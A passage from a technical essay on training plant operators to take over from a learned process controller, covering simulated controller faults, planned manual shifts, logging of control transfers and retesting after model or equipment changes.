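In one session, a trainee raised the oxygen flow much faster than the air and nitrogen flows, and the argon reading began to climb towards the level that can cause a blockage. The trainee handed control to the safety supervisor. Because the process reacts slowly, the reading kept rising for a while before it recovered. The supervisor kept control until the trainee gave the command for manual operation.

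The exercise teaches trainees a valuable lesson: giving up control early is better than making a bad situation worse. But most of the exercise runs in the opposite direction to an emergency handback. The trainee chooses when to take the plant back, after the algorithm has steadied it.

The troublemaker comes closer to the real problem. It has one normal mode and nine faulty ones, which involve wrong targets, badly coordinated valve movements, false measurements or combinations of these. The trainee has to notice the fault and take over before the plant's alarm sounds. But a trainee who knows that most modes are faulty will be suspicious, so the exercise trains diagnosis better than vigilance. It would be more realistic, though duller, if nine in ten sessions were normal.

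There is very little evidence for the method. Yang and colleagues compared two novices, one taught by the shadow operator and one by the plant's chief operator. In the last six of 27 examinations, the novice taught by the shadow operator averaged 91.7 points out of 100, and the other averaged 85.3. The novice taught by the shadow operator also took over sooner in three tests with faulty decisions. With only one person in each group, the differences may be due to the people rather than the teaching. Yang and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more participants.

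The delay before a takeover matters whichever method is better. The shortest delay after a wrong decision was 114 seconds, in a test where both trainees had the job of catching the algorithm's mistakes. In a slow process, the effects of a bad command take time to appear, and until then operators may see nothing unusual on the screen.

### Running the plant by hand on purpose

A plant can also maintain operators' skills by switching the learned controller off at planned times. This uses more steam, and the figures from Yokkaichi help to estimate how much. If manual control uses 100 units of steam where the controller uses 60, each hour by hand uses two-thirds more steam. If five crews each run one eight-hour shift by hand every month, manual control takes up 40 of about 730 hours. Total steam use then rises by a little under 4%, so the plant keeps most of the saving, and each crew adjusts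 the valves by hand about 32 times a month.

A better objection is that manual running creates chances for error that would not otherwise exist. Some processes also change too fast for anyone to control by hand, so practice for those belongs in the simulator. Elsewhere, operators can practise on the plant during a steady period, with a second operator present and the safety filter and safety trip active. The learned controller can run in shadow mode so that the crew can later compare its proposed actions with their own. Staff at Yokkaichi say they have picked up new techniques by watching the AI, but, as Bainbridge argued, people learn a process mainly by acting on it.

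Operators who take manual control during steady periods learn the feel of the process but very little about emergencies. A sensible programme therefore combines planned manual shifts for practising routine control with unannounced simulator faults for practising diagnosis. Each manual shift also includes a switch to manual and a switch back, so the plant can test these switches during ordinary training. Five crews make 120 such switches a year. If none of them produces a jump, the failure rate for planned switches is at most about 2.5%.

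### What to log and when to test again

An investigator needs to reconstruct who was commanding the valve at every second, and why. For each transfer, the log should hold:

- the trigger and its value, who requested the transfer and when the basic control system confirmed it;
- the command that the learned controller proposed, the command the filter sent and the measured valve position;
- everything the operator entered, including commands that the system refused;
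- the versions of the model and the control software, the limits in force and the date of the last sensor calibration.

All the clocks have to agree. If the clock on the learned controller's computer runs eight seconds ahead of the basic control system's, a command that caused an alarm can seem to have come after the alarm.

The log should also cover handbacks that nearly happened, such as a filter correction that stopped after a minute. Some of the best evidence is not recorded automatically. For example, a record of valve positions would not have included the phone calls at Yokkaichi. Operators therefore need an easy way to note that they considered taking over and decided against it.

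Any change that could alter the handback calls for new tests, but seldom for all of them.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Fault simulations, hardware tests and a period in shadow mode; operator trials if the plant now behaves differently before a handback |
| New valve, or a new or recalibrated sensor | Trigger thresholds, the filter's model and the cooling delay |
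| Update to the control system's software | Hardware tests in every mode, including a lost connection |
| New alarm setting, trigger or limit | Switching analysis, fault simulations and the operator's time margin |
| New screen, smaller crew or many new operators | Unwarned operator trials |

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a piece of evidence applies to. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both accounts may be true if the old model would also have worked after that shutdown, or if they refer to different shutdowns. But the 35 days and the four years do not cover one unchanged controller, so it would be wrong for a safety case to add them together.

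Returning to an old model is also a change that needs testing. Staff at Yokkaichi said that if the next version did not work, they could easily return to the current one. That is a good safeguard in the first week, but after a year of changes to the plant, such as a new valve and recalibrated sensors, the old model has never run on the plant in its present state. It should at least repeat the fault simulations and a period in shadow mode before it controls the valve again.

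Engineers should add every real handback to the set of simulated faults and test each later version of the controller against it.
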